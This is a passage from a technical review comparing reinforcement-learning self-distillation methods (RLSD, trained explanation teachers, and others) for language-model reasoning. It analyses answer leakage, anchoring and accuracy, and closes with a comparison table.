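Yang and colleagues propose replacing OPSD with RLSD, which keeps the informed teacher but gives it much less control. In RLSD, the reward determines which tokens become more probable, rather than the teacher's predictions as in OPSD, and the teacher only adjusts the size of each change.

The student writes a group of attempts, and each gets an advantage A as in GRPO. For each token the student wrote, the method computes a weight:

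w = T/S if A is positive, and w = S/T if A is negative

Advantage of the token = A · [ (1 − λ) + λ · clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) ]

Clipping replaces weights below 0.8 with 0.8 and weights above 1.2 with 1.2. The factor in square brackets is always positive, so it can't change the sign of A.

In the group with two right attempts out of eight, A is +1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. Suppose λ is 0.5, the student gives "20%" a probability of 0.6, and the teacher gives it 0.9. In a right attempt, w is 1.5, which clipping reduces to 1.2, and the token's advantage rises to +1.90. In a wrong attempt, w is 0.67, which clipping raises to 0.8, and the penalty shrinks to −0.52.

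The parameter λ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 over the first 50 steps. The teacher can therefore change a token's advantage by at most 10%, and after step 50 the method is ordinary GRPO. As a result, a solution can have only a small effect on the student's style.

Yang and colleagues tested RLSD on five image-reasoning benchmarks. After 200 steps, their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.18%, compared with 53.86% for GRPO, 52.49% for OPSD and 51.49% before training. The comparison with GRPO is fairer, because the OPSD run used a much higher learning rate and its teacher saw full reasoning traces, while RLSD's saw only final answers. The 2.3-point gain over GRPO is surprisingly large for adjustments of up to 10% that last only 50 steps. It also comes from one model, so it needs replication.

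They also claim that RLSD is structurally immune to leakage. Part of their proof is that the update covers only tokens the student sampled, so a phrase that only the teacher would write gets no reinforcement. This is correct for phrases the student never writes. But a language model gives almost every token some probability, and a model that has read many worked solutions may occasionally write "the reference solution" unprompted.

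Suppose one of the two correct attempts at the coat problem includes "the reference solution also gives $40". The attempt has a positive advantage, so training makes all of its tokens more probable, including those in the citation.

The teacher may even add to the problem. With the answer in its prompt, it probably assigns "reference" a higher probability than the student does. The word would then get up to 10% more credit in a right attempt and up to 10% less blame in a wrong one. If citations were equally common in right and wrong attempts, GRPO would neither encourage nor discourage them on average, but RLSD would encourage them slightly. This follows from the formula, though Yang and colleagues don't discuss it.

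The risk is still much lower than in OPSD, where the teacher pushes the student toward the word "reference" whether or not the student has written it. Yang and colleagues report leak counts for OPSD and its variants but not for RLSD, so the size of the remaining effect is unknown.

Like GRPO, RLSD teaches the student nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, because the teacher's weights can't change an advantage of zero. Wu and colleagues make the same criticism. The method can improve learning on problems the student sometimes solves, but it can't use a reference solution to help the student solve new ones.

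### Rewarding explanations that a student could follow

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) trains a teacher model to explain solutions. The teacher receives a problem and its solution, then writes a trace that connects them. It earns more reward when a student model given the trace assigns the solution a higher probability. A penalty applies to the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions, made with the solution in view, and the student's predictions without it.

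On the coat problem, the sentence "the answer key gives $40" would make the solution easy to predict, but the second part of the reward penalizes it because a student without the key would assign it low probability. A proper derivation scores well on both parts. The objective resembles the one for π-Distill's teacher, but here the reward depends on how well the trace explains a known solution.

This method works even on problems the teacher could never solve, because the teacher is always given the solution. Cetin and colleagues found that explanations from a 7-billion-parameter teacher trained students better than processed traces from much larger models. However, a plausible explanation need not be valid. A trace with only the claim that the rise and the cut "cancel out" also leads a reader to expect $40, and it might seem natural to a weak student. The claim is true of these two percentages,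 but the trace includes no reason for it, and most rises and cuts don't cancel.

### How the methods compare

The accuracy figures below come from different models, tests and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A dash means no measurement was reported in the main experiments.

| Method | Explicit leakage | Anchoring | Accuracy | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan (*Is More Privileged Information Better?*) | Student responses: 3.0% → 0.5% | — | 1.8 to 2.6 points above OPSD, or −0.7 to +0.7 with one checkpoint | A 35B model writes the plans once |
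| Category hint (Tian and colleagues) | — | — | −0.3 to +1.2 points against the full solution | A large model writes the hints once |
| Masked views (Saadi and Wang) | — | Less sensitive to the choice of solution on 80.4% of problems | 0.5 to 1.3 points above OPSD | Four teacher passes per attempt |
| Three hints (*AVSD*) | — | — | 2.2 to 3.2 points above OPSD in its own tests, 0.3 to 1.4 below in another | Three teacher passes per attempt |
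| Skeleton (Peng and colleagues) | — | Trajectory score: 47.5 → 33.3 | Up to about 10 points above suppression, but below the untrained model on AIME | Two writing stages, and a fine-tuned 235B teacher for the best version |
| Projection with critiques (Wu and colleagues) | Training traces: 0.015 matches each, against 26.35 for ordinary hinted traces | Probabilistic: 6.64%, against 13.57% for ordinary hinted traces | 4.9 to 5.2 points above continued reinforcement learning | Up to 64 continuations per problem, plus critiques |
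| RLSD (Yang and colleagues) | — | — | 2.3 points above GRPO, 3.7 above OPSD | A verifier, and one teacher pass per attempt |
| Rewarded explanations (Cetin and colleagues) | — | — | Better than traces from much larger models | Reinforcement learning for the teacher |
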